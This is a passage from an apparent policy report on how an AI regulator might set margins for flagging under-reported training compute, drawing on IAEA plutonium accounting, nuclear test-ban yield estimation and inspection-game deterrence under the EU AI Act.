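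An authority will usually hear about its false alarms, because developers complain, but seldom about its misses. This could tempt it to keep widening the margin. Some misses come to light later, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel through which people who work with providers can report violations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends that organisations record both kinds of error, since a checker that rejected everything would otherwise appear to have perfect detection. To measure its misses, an authority could ask a cooperating developer to file deliberately understated test declarations.

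### The decision rule

An authority should flag a declaration when

probability of under-reporting × cost of a miss > probability of honesty × cost of a false alarm.

If the authority has seen the discrepancy ratio and estimates a 5% chance that the developer understated its compute, a flag is worthwhile when a miss would be more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

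odds of understatement after the measurement = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often an understated declaration would produce the measured result than an honest one would. If x is the logarithm of the discrepancy ratio, f is true compute divided by declared compute, and the errors are normal,

likelihood ratio = e^([x × ln f − ½(ln f)²] ÷ u²).

The invented run has a ratio of 1.23 and u = 0.14. If 2% of developers declare half their true compute and the rest are honest, an honest developer is more than 100 times as likely to produce this ratio as one that understates, because a twofold understatement would usually produce a ratio near 2. The chance that this developer understated its compute therefore falls from 2% to about 0.02%. If the 2% instead use 1.3 times what they declare, they are almost three times as likely as honest developers to produce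 a ratio of 1.23, and the chance rises to between 5% and 6%. In this second case, the authority should flag the run if it considers a miss more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm.

The best margin is the ratio at which the two sides of the decision rule are equal. The table shows this margin for the case where 2% of developers understate their compute by a factor of two.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Best margin, u = 0.14 | Best margin, u = 0.30 |
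|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

With the better meter, a thousandfold change in the harm of missed under-reporting relative to a false alarm moves the margin only from 1.58 to 1.30. The authority does not need to know the relative harm precisely, because honest developers and those that declare half their compute produce very different ratios of metered to declared compute. With the weaker meter, the same change moves the margin from 2.34 to 0.96, and a margin of 0.96 would flag more than half of honest developers. Better measurement makes it easier to agree on a margin, because people who disagree about the relative harm will still arrive at similar numbers.

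An authority can also start with a false-alarm rate and work out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify it. At u = 0.14, a 1% rate makes sense against twofold understatements if a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 5% rate only if it is about 3,000 times as bad.

The case for a narrow margin is stronger when understatements are smaller. If 2% of developers used 1.3 times the compute they declared, and a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best margin would be 1.08. That would flag 29% of honest developers, which is hardly practical if every flag leads to a full examination.

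### How many flags would be correct

Suppose an authority receives 100 declarations a year and two of them give half the true figure. The table shows the average results.

| Meter and false-alarm rate | False flags | Understatements caught | Understatements missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.14, 5% | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 29% |
| u = 0.14, 1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 67% |
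| u = 0.30, 5% | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 23% |
| u = 0.30, 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but a flagged developer is only 29% likely to have understated its compute, not 95%, because there are 49 honest developers for every dishonest one. If just one declaration in 500 were understated, that likelihood would fall to about 4%.

With the better meter, the 1% rate is clearly preferable against twofold understatements because it removes about four false flags a year and misses almost nothing. With the weaker meter, switching to the 1% rate also removes four false flags a year but adds half a missed understatement a year. By the decision rule, the switch is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm.

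These figures assume one comparison per declaration. If the authority compared five training stages separately, each at a 5% false-alarm rate and with independent errors, an honest developer would have a 23% chance of at least one flag. To keep the total near 5%, the authority would need a rate of about 1% per stage.

### How many declarations there might be

Judging by an April 2025 forecast, 100 declarations a year is plausible for 2028. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's AI compute, assumed that 30–40% of it would train released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as it was divided in 2017–2023. The table gives their median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

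| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals. The medians imply 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, and the upper estimates imply 105.

The available counts fit Kumar and Manning's forecast so far. Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025, roughly halfway between the forecast's medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025. That count is too old to test the forecast for 2026. A separate Epoch AI projection gives around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, slightly more than the forecast's 24. Both projections extrapolate from Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projections would be.

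An authority would also have to check models declared below the threshold, since a developer avoiding the rules would declare its model there. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are under 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out being over. If there were again two such models for every three above the threshold, the authority would have about 80 declarations to check for the 48 new models estimated for 2028, or about 175 for the upper estimate of 105. Checking every model down to 10^24 FLOP could be far more work, since by the end of 2023 Epoch AI's database held 19 models above 10^24 FLOP but only 4 above 10^25.

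An EU authority could receive fewer declarations than this, because some developers will not offer their models in Europe, or more, because companies that substantially modify a model may have to declare it again. Kumar and Manning warn that growth in the number of models could strain regulators. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly to keep that number manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would keep the number steadier, at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

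### A cheap comparison followed by an independent check

An authority can also test in two stages, first using a narrow margin to flag developers and then applying a more intensive check only to those flagged. It would act only against developers that fail both.

If the errors in the two checks are independent, their false-alarm rates multiply. If the first check flags 20% of honest developers and the second wrongly fails 5% of those, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. The chances of catching an understatement multiply too, so the second check always misses some of the understatements that the first one flagged. The table compares this procedure with a single test that has the same 1% false-alarm rate, and assumes that the second check catches 95% of the understatements that reach it.

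| True compute ÷ declared compute | u = 0.14, one test | u = 0.14, two tests | u = 0.30, one test | u = 0.30, two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 32% | 81% | 7% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 93% | 16% | 66% |
| 2.0 | 99.5% | 95% | 49% | 88% |

Two tests do much better than one whenever the first comparison cannot separate honest from understated declarations. They do slightly worse for twofold understatements at u = 0.14, because the first comparison already catches nearly all of them and the second check wrongly clears 5%.

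With the better meter, a first check that flags 20% of honest developers has a margin of 1.13. The invented run, with a ratio of 1.23, would pass a single test with a margin of 1.26, but it exceeds 1.13 and would go to the second check. About 21 of every 100 other declarations would also go to the second check. Fully examining all of them would take 11 people, at half a staff-year each, so the authority would need to settle most cases with a few questions.

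Erben and colleagues suggest asking the developer to justify its estimates in detail and to include the inputs to its calculations. The AI Office already makes requests of this general type. It sent its first formal ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer, writes that they were less simple than that suggests. The developer's answers can clear up a misread counting rule, but they are not an independent check.

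Baker and colleagues propose that an inspector check a developer's declaration by re-running samples of the training. The inspector would pick random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and repeat the training between them. If the developer had declared fewer steps than it ran, the repeated training should stop short of the later checkpoint. The inspector would also have to confirm that the run's earliest checkpoint contained random starting values, because otherwise the developer could leave out any training that came before it.

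Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a two-stage procedure of this kind on three small model designs. A statistical screen compared each run's parameter adjustments with those of a reference run, and a spot-check re-ran ten random segments. If a share s of a run is fabricated and the checker draws k segments, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k,

provided that the developer cannot tell in advance which segments the checker will draw. With 10% of the run fabricated, ten segments should miss it at most 35% of the time, and in the experiments they missed it 31–49% of the time. Catching 95% of such runs would take 29 segments. The statistical screen could barely tell fabricated runs from honest ones, so the spot-check did nearly all the work. The two stages together rejected no honest runs for two of the designs and 4.4% for the third.

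These models had at most 500,000 parameters, and the tests covered fabricated and tampered training rather than understated compute. The reference run was also as long as the training itself, which nobody could afford for a frontier model. Re-running a few segments is more realistic. If the developer of the hypothetical run had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating 29 segments would take its 16,384 chips about 15 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for the H100, that would cost about $490,000. If the developer had left out steps throughout the run, a single segment costing about $17,000 could reveal it. An examiner should therefore start with one or two segments and pay for more only if doubts remain.

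A separate physical measurement could test some explanations with less effort. For example, a monitor of the current supplied to a chip could test a developer's claim that part of the logged compute went to serving users. In Kimpson's laboratory experiment, such a monitor gave false positives for 0.6% of readings while the chip generated text and 0.1% while it was idle. Even these rates would produce many false readings over several weeks, so an examiner should look at the share of time the monitor spends in alarm rather than at any single alarm.

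Benchmark scores also provide evidence that does not depend on the meter, and Erben and colleagues would investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But Epoch AI found that compute estimates based on benchmarks were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model trained with 7.9×10^24 FLOP, this method gave 1.5×10^25, which wrongly placed it above the EU threshold. Such estimates are accurate enough to justify questioning a developer, but not to confirm a twofold understatement.

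### When both checks share an error

The false-alarm rates of two checks can be multiplied only if a developer that fails the first by bad luck is no more likely than any other to fail the second. This is not the case when the checks share a calibration error. If each check uses a margin with a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.25%. If both rely on the same meter calibration, and calibration error accounts for half of u² as in the illustrative values, the combined rate is 1.2%, about five times as high.

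If the calibration happened to be 20% too high, each check would flag 31% of honest developers, and more than 9% would fail both. An authority that trusted the 0.25% figure would then be very confident in accusations caused by its own meter's error. Misreading a counting rule can also cause false accusations. If an examiner wrongly assumes that a developer used no recomputation, a second meter will confirm the high reading, whereas re-running a segment with its original settings would expose the mistake.

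Nguyen and colleagues tuned the statistical screen to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, but with new reference runs it rejected 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% on average for the three designs. Most of the excess came from one atypical reference run per design, which introduced a shared error into the verdict on every run compared with it. They suggest calibrating each screen on several reference runs.

A second check cannot catch under-reporting that the first one misses, because the authority never applies it to declarations that pass the first. If the meter read 20% low, almost four in five developers that used 1.3 times their declared compute would pass even the narrow margin of 1.13. The authority could guard against this by also applying the second check to a few randomly chosen declarations that pass. If the re-runs kept showing more operations per step than the meter had recorded, the authority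 should recalibrate the meter and recalculate the earlier ratios.

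## How nuclear verification set margins for plutonium and test yields

Governments have faced a similar problem with plutonium and underground nuclear tests. International inspectors compare the plutonium in a plant with the amount in its accounts, and the two rarely match exactly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, and for years afterwards each had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic recordings. In both cases, experts argued about how large a gap should count as suspicious.

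### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that no country diverts material to weapons. At most reactors, inspectors can count fuel assemblies. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from spent fuel and handles it as solutions and powders, so the operator has to measure it. At the end of each accounting period, the operator takes stock and calculates

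material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 310 kg at the end. It should have 350 kg left, so 40 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA (2022) treats a non-zero result as normal for such plants in its safeguards glossary, because of measurement error and the nature of bulk processing. The result can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

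The IAEA judges whether 40 kg is significant by comparing it with the standard deviation of the result, which combines the measurement errors in all four terms. Traditionally, a result is significant only if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero.

The IAEA also needs to decide how much missing plutonium it wants to detect. It uses a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary set a goal of detecting a sudden removal of separated plutonium within a month, because turning pure plutonium compounds into weapon components could take only one to three weeks.

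The same edition gave target detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), with a false-alarm probability of 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50% and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate. Inspectors use these levels to decide how many items to check, but according to the glossary, the detection probability they achieve may be lower.

The numerical goals came from an IAEA advisory group in 1977. The Agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

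### The large-plant problem

The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its material balance. That is precise by the standards of compute metering, but for a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

An authority that accepts 5% false alarms and 5% misses can reliably detect a loss no smaller than 3.29 standard deviations, by the same formula as for compute. In this example, that is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Accepting a 90% detection probability lowers it only to 234 kg. The missing 40 kg is five significant quantities but only half a standard deviation, so it would attract no attention.

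If someone removed 8 kg of plutonium over the year, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the loss about 6% of the time, so inspectors would be almost as likely to flag the plant if nothing were missing. Inspectors could reliably detect an 8 kg loss at a plant that handled 240 kg a year with the same 1% uncertainty.

In his 1990 paper "Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?" Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its own detection goals at bulk-handling plants. About fifteen years later, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisited Miller's paper and found that the goals had not changed. It urged the IAEA not to neglect basic accounting while pursuing broader reforms.

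### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

The IAEA's first response was to close the accounts more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed stock records and shares them with inspectors almost as they change. The table shows the effect for the 8-tonne plant if the error is always 1% of the plutonium processed in each accounting period.

| Accounts closed | Plutonium processed | Standard deviation | Smallest loss reliably detected in one period |
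|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

The table makes weekly accounts look more sensitive than they are because it leaves out errors in measuring the stock. Suppose the plant always has 500 kg in its tanks and pipes and measures it to within 1%, with independent errors each time. Each balance then includes two stock measurements with errors of about 5 kg each, and the smallest loss that weekly accounts can reliably detect rises from 5 kg to 24 kg. The operator may also have to estimate the part of this stock that is inside running equipment.

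Frequent accounting also detects sudden removals better than slow ones. A thief who took 8 kg evenly over a year would remove only 0.67 kg a month, far too little to notice in any monthly balance. Adding up the twelve balances helps if their errors are independent, because the standard deviation for the year falls from 80 kg to 23 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss falls to 76 kg. But if the same calibration error affects every month, the standard deviation stays at 80 kg, and monthly accounting detects the slow loss no better than yearly accounting.

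False alarms add up over repeated balances, as they do when training stages are compared separately. If each monthly balance has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, an honest operator would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

The IAEA also avoided relying on measurement alone. It describes material accounting as the safeguards measure of fundamental importance, with containment and surveillance as complements. Seals can show that nobody has opened a container, and cameras can record movements that the operator did not report. At plants with large amounts of plutonium, inspectors may also stay on site continuously to watch important operations.

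J. E. Lovett defended this kind of system in a periodical of the American Physical Society (July 1990), arguing that safeguards for reprocessing could be effective. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) reported that automation and remote handling protect workers from radiation and save money, but may make the material harder for inspectors to reach.

Miller's criticism applies most strongly to accounting by itself. Seals and cameras can make theft much harder even if they don't reduce the 80 kg standard deviation. An authority that adds such measures may be right to feel more confident, but it can't easily quantify the improvement, because the chance that a camera will detect a theft is much harder to calculate than the chance that a balance will.

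### Estimating the size of a nuclear test

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990. In 1976, each announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

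An explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, and instruments thousands of kilometres away record them. Seismologists measure the size of a wave, correct it for distance and local conditions, and express it as a magnitude. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula of the type

magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield).

They find A and B from explosions whose yields they already know. The main American review of the method, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress, describes accuracy with a "factor of uncertainty". A factor of 2 means the true yield should be between half and twice the estimate in 95% of cases. On the logarithmic scale used for compute, this is a standard uncertainty of ln 2 ÷ 1.96, or 0.35.

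The table converts the office's figures for different methods. The last two columns assume normally distributed errors and, as before, 5% rates for false alarms and misses.

| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty | Reading that 5% of tests at exactly 150 kt would exceed | Smallest yield caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as officials usually quoted it | 2 | 0.35 | 268 kt | 480 kt |
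| Several seismic methods combined, uncalibrated | 1.5 | 0.21 | 211 kt | 296 kt |
| The same methods after calibration | 1.3 | 0.13 | 187 kt | 233 kt |
| Radiochemical analysis | 1.1 | 0.05 | 162 kt | 176 kt |

The combined uncertainty assumed for the invented training run, 0.141, corresponds to a factor of 1.32, which is close to the factor seismologists expected after calibration.

Combining seismic methods makes yield estimates more accurate because each type of wave has its own random errors. For tests in Nevada, the three main methods had uncertainty factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13. A weighted average of all three had a factor of 1.33, as the standard formula for independent errors predicts. But averaging cannot remove the error from applying the Nevada formula to a site with different geology.

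### The bias between Nevada and Semipalatinsk

American seismologists had worked out their conversion formula mainly from US tests in Nevada, with some French ones. Nevada is geologically young, and the unusually hot and perhaps partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion there looks larger than an identical one in Nevada.

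The Office of Technology Assessment puts the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, or about a factor of 2 in the size of the waves. The error in yield is larger because magnitude rises slowly with yield. If B is 0.8, an illustrative value, then without a correction a 150-kiloton Soviet test would look like one of about 360 to 470 kilotons.

The US government did apply a correction, but for years it had only indirect evidence of how large it should be. Researchers compared different types of waves, studied heat flow and looked at how quickly high-frequency waves faded. The government averaged their estimates and raised the correction several times in about a decade, as scientific panels repeatedly recommended. Each increase lowered the estimated yields of past Soviet tests.

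### Accusations of Soviet cheating

In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. The evidence was weaker than this suggests. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

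If a country tests close to the limit, some estimates will probably exceed it. Even with a perfect correction for geology, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would produce estimates above 150. With a factor of 2 uncertainty, 20 such tests would have a 92% chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the estimates for Soviet tests were all within the range expected from tests at or below the limit. Statistical studies, including an early one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, also found the pattern consistent with compliance.

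Evernden and Marsh made a similar case in *Physics Today* in 1987, blaming uncorrected geological differences for overly high yield estimates and false claims of cheating. Evernden had taken part in the Office of Technology Assessment's workshops, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports sceptics' argument that a factor-of-2 uncertainty in yield estimates made the treaty basically unverifiable. The Defense Department told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300.

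The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test would produce an estimate of 150 or less under once in 40 times, and three such tests would all do so about once in 64,000. This reply is a little too reassuring, because a test can escape accusation with any estimate that could plausibly come from a legal test, including some above 150 kilotons. With a margin at 268 kilotons, a single 300-kiloton test would pass 38% of the time, and three in a row about 5% of the time. A long series of large violations was therefore unlikely to go unnoticed, but seismic estimates could not rule out one or two.

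The office also argued that random error does not create a safe opportunity to cheat, since a country can't know in advance whether the error will make its test look smaller or larger. But if American estimates were consistently biased low and Soviet officials knew it, they could plan tests that exceeded the limit and still appeared to comply.

### Where to draw the line

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a yield estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before one could conclude that a violation was likely. It based this on the allowance for error that police make when enforcing a speed limit.

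This informal rule agrees well with the statistics if the measurements are precise. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a test at exactly 150 kilotons would read above 185 kilotons about 6% of the time, compared with 28% for a factor of 2.

The two countries had also dealt with errors in predicting a device's yield, since a weapon designed for 145 kilotons might produce 155. After talks in 1974 and 1976, they agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either country could ask for consultations. FAS's *TTBT* reproduces the text of this understanding, which American officials made public when they sent the treaty to the Senate.

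The agreement did not quantify "slight". The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that a country could exploit this by risking one or two tests a little over the limit and calling them accidents. It advised choosing a limit where small breaches would not matter much militarily.

The standard for measurement accuracy became stricter over time. In 1974, American officials considered a factor of 2 at 90% confidence adequate. The Office of Technology Assessment equates this to a factor of about 2.5 at 95% confidence, although a normal distribution gives about 2.3. By 1988, the accepted standard was a factor of 1.3. Many people believed officials had chosen this number to match a new on-site system they favoured. The office objected that officials should base the standard on how much protection the country needs, not on what a particular instrument can do.

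### Joint calibration

The new system was called CORRTEX. Technicians drilled a second hole beside the one holding the nuclear device and lowered a cable into it. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable and short-circuited it progressively. Instruments at the surface recorded how quickly the intact part got shorter. Analysts calculated the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock.

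CORRTEX measured yields above 50 kilotons with an uncertainty factor of about 1.3. The administration proposed using it for every test above that size, which would have required foreign staff and equipment at the test site each time. CORRTEX also could not detect unannounced tests.

The Office of Technology Assessment preferred to use CORRTEX to calibrate the seismic method. Scientists would measure a few explosions with both methods to learn how strongly the rock at the Soviet site transmitted seismic waves. Distant stations could then estimate yields about as accurately as CORRTEX, without anyone visiting the site.

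The original treaty called for each country, after ratification, to supply geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each geologically distinct testing area. But the other side would have had no independent way to check those yields, so many experts doubted that the data would be worth much.

In July 1987, Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure yields at the Soviet test site with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments, and proposed that Soviet scientists do the same in Nevada. Teams from each country visited the other's site in January 1988, and the two countries carried out the joint experiment later that year, with one explosion at each site.

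In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed new verification protocols, which provided for on-site yield measurements of the CORRTEX type, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force that December. The vote ended what van der Vink and Paine call a nearly decade-long debate. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study.

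### What carries over to training compute

The large-plant problem also applies to compute. If the percentage measurement error stays the same, the amount of compute a developer could hide grows with the size of the run. With the illustrative uncertainty of 0.141, an authority can reliably detect a developer that used 1.59 times what it declared. For a declaration of 10^25 FLOP, the excess is 5.9×10^24 FLOP. For 10^26 FLOP, it is 5.9×10^25 FLOP, enough for almost six additional models at the EU's systemic-risk threshold. To reliably detect an extra 10^25 FLOP in a run declared at 10^26, the authority would need a combined uncertainty of about 3%.

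An authority could therefore consider the absolute gap between metered and declared compute as well as their ratio. The IAEA does something similar with inconsistencies in a plant's records, treating any that involve a significant quantity or more as possible anomalies. The invented run's ratio of 1.23 leaves 1.64×10^24 FLOP unexplained. The same ratio for a declaration of 10^26 FLOP would leave 2.3×10^25 FLOP unexplained, which seems worth a closer look even if both runs are within the margin.

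The test-ban dispute is a good argument for calibrating the meter jointly before anyone makes an accusation. The authority and the developer could run a job of known size on the developer's cluster and check the meter together. If this check showed that the invented run's meter read 10% high, the reconciled count would fall from 8.64×10^24 to 7.9×10^24 FLOP, and the discrepancy ratio from 1.23 to 1.12. If it read 10% low, the count would rise to 9.6×10^24 FLOP and the ratio to 1.37.

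The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a calibration explosion might be valid only for a limited area with similar rock, and recommended banning tests outside calibrated sites. Compute metering would likewise need a separate calibration for each kind of chip and workload. Banning uncalibrated clusters would probably be too strict, but an authority could allow for greater uncertainty when it assesses them.

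After the first calibrations, the authority could keep improving its estimates with ordinary inspection data. The IAEA pairs plant operators' measurements with those of its own inspectors and uses them to estimate the random and systematic errors of each. The authority could do the same with metered and declared compute, using declarations it has confirmed.

### What does not carry over

Apart from a small amount that decays, which operators account for, any missing plutonium must still be somewhere. If an inspector doubts the accounts, the operator can stop the plant, clean out the pipes and measure the stock again. Computation leaves no such stock to measure. An inspector can use a saved copy of the model to repeat part of the training, but can't tell from it what else the chips did that month.

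A nuclear test is more like a training run in this respect, because both are one-time events. But other countries can record signals from a test with their own instruments. Most evidence about a training run stays inside the developer's data centre, so the authority depends far more on the developer's cooperation and on tamper-resistant meters. Analysts could also look for patterns across more than 200 Soviet tests, whereas a developer may train only one or two models near a legal threshold in a year, too few to show whether its declarations are consistently low.

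Chip time is the closest thing to a conserved quantity in computing, since each chip has exactly 24 hours a day. An authority could borrow the form of the plutonium equation:

unaccounted chip-hours = available chip-hours − declared training − other recorded work − confirmed idle time.

The 16,384 chips in the invented run provide 11.8 million chip-hours over a 30-day month, and the declared run uses 8.4 million. If records of other jobs and idle time cover another 3.1 million, about 300,000 remain unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform roughly 4×10^23 FLOP in that time. Unlike a plutonium balance, this one can come out at zero even when the compute figure is wrong, because it counts chip-hours, not operations.

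## How developers respond to a known margin

The calculations so far took each understatement as given, but a developer that knows the margin can decide whether to understate its compute, and by how much, based on its chance of being caught. Game theorists have studied such problems since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on arms inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends the ordinary statistical test into a game between an inspector and a party with something to hide.

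### The inspection game

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an arms control game in which an honest party neither gains nor loses. A party that breaks the rules gains if it goes undetected and is penalized if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses whether or not it catches the violation, because its main aim is to prevent violations rather than punish them.

Suppose neither the authority nor the developers can commit to a strategy in advance. If the authority examined every declaration thoroughly, developers would be honest and the examinations would look like a waste of money. If it then stopped, developers would again gain by understating. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where passengers have no reason to prefer paying or dodging the fare when the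 chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With an illustrative €3 fare and €60 fine, that chance is 5%.

In this situation, a larger fine leads the auditor to check less often, while the rate of violations depends only on the auditor's own costs and benefits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to AI systems, describes this as a "paradox of penalties".

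An inspector's reluctance to call alarms can make violations much more likely. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, calculated this effect for a nuclear plant. When they raised the inspector's loss for calling an alarm from 10% to 90% of the loss for missing a diversion, the probability that the operator would divert material rose from 6% to 84%, while the test's error rates hardly changed. If developers know that an authority is afraid of disputes, it might therefore see many violations even with a good meter.

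The outcome is better if the inspector can commit to a rule in advance. In a version that Avenhaus takes from a book written with M. J. Canty, the inspector always checks and announces the false-alarm rate beforehand. For a compute meter with a known uncertainty, that rate fixes the margin, so a developer can work out its chance of being flagged for any understatement. The inspector does best by choosing the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspected party gains nothing by cheating, and the inspected party then obeys the rules. At exactly that rate it would do equally well by cheating, but Avenhaus and Zamir point out that a slightly stricter test makes honesty the better choice. An authority can therefore gain by announcing its rule, provided that developers believe the rule will be applied.

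### The deterrence condition

Let P be the probability that the authority catches and penalises an understatement. An honest developer gets 0. One that understates gains with probability 1 − P and pays the penalty with probability P, so understating does not pay if

(1 − P) × gain < P × penalty,

which is the same as

P > gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

The AI Act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises above €15 million only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Suppose a developer would gain €10 million by understating its training compute, perhaps through cheaper safety work and an earlier release. For a €15 million fine to deter this, P, the chance of being fined, must exceed 10 ÷ (10 + 15), or 40%.

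| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Detection needed at the maximum fine | Detection needed at a fifth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 million or less | €15 million | 40% | 77% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 25% | 63% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% | 14% |

The last column matters because the European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider an infringement's nature, gravity and duration, and to keep any fine proportionate. A first offence involving a small understatement would probably not receive the maximum fine.

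The table also assumes the same gain for every developer. A large company might gain much more than €10 million by releasing a model a few months earlier. With a gain of €100 million and a fine of €300 million, P must exceed 25% rather than 3%.

The formula treats the penalty as the developer's overall loss when caught, so it assumes that the developer also forfeits its gain. If the developer kept the €10 million and paid €15 million, its net loss would be only €5 million, and P would have to exceed 67%. The truth is probably between these cases, because the Commission can make the developer do the safety work it avoided but cannot undo an early release. Restrictions on market access or reputational damage would raise the penalty.

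False alarms weaken deterrence because honest developers suffer from them too. If α is the false-alarm rate, Avenhaus's condition becomes

P > (gain + α × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (gain + penalty).

With α at 5% and a false alarm costing the developer €1 million, the required P rises only from 40% to 40.2%. But if the authority treated every flag as proof and imposed the full €15 million, P would have to be 43%, because honesty would offer less protection from a fine.

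### From a flag to a fine

P is smaller than the chance of a flag, because the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A high discrepancy ratio cannot establish that by itself. The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An examiner could therefore formally request the compute figure and the records behind it. A developer that repeated a false figure would then risk a fine for the reply as well.

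Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can ask to see the file. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case, but it can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false information.

These safeguards protect honest developers but will also let some real understatements go unpunished. Suppose, for illustration, that the Commission could prove 60% of the understatements it flagged. To fine 40% of understating developers, it would have to flag 67% of them. If developers also kept their gains even when fined, a €15 million fine would not deter them, because even if every understatement were flagged, the expected fine would be €9 million against a gain of €10 million.

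The table shows the widest margin that would deter each size of understatement, assuming the combined uncertainty of 0.141 from the earlier example. The percentages in brackets are the shares of honest developers the authority would flag.

| True compute ÷ declared compute | If 40% must be flagged | If 67% must be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.14 (18%) | 1.03 (40%) |
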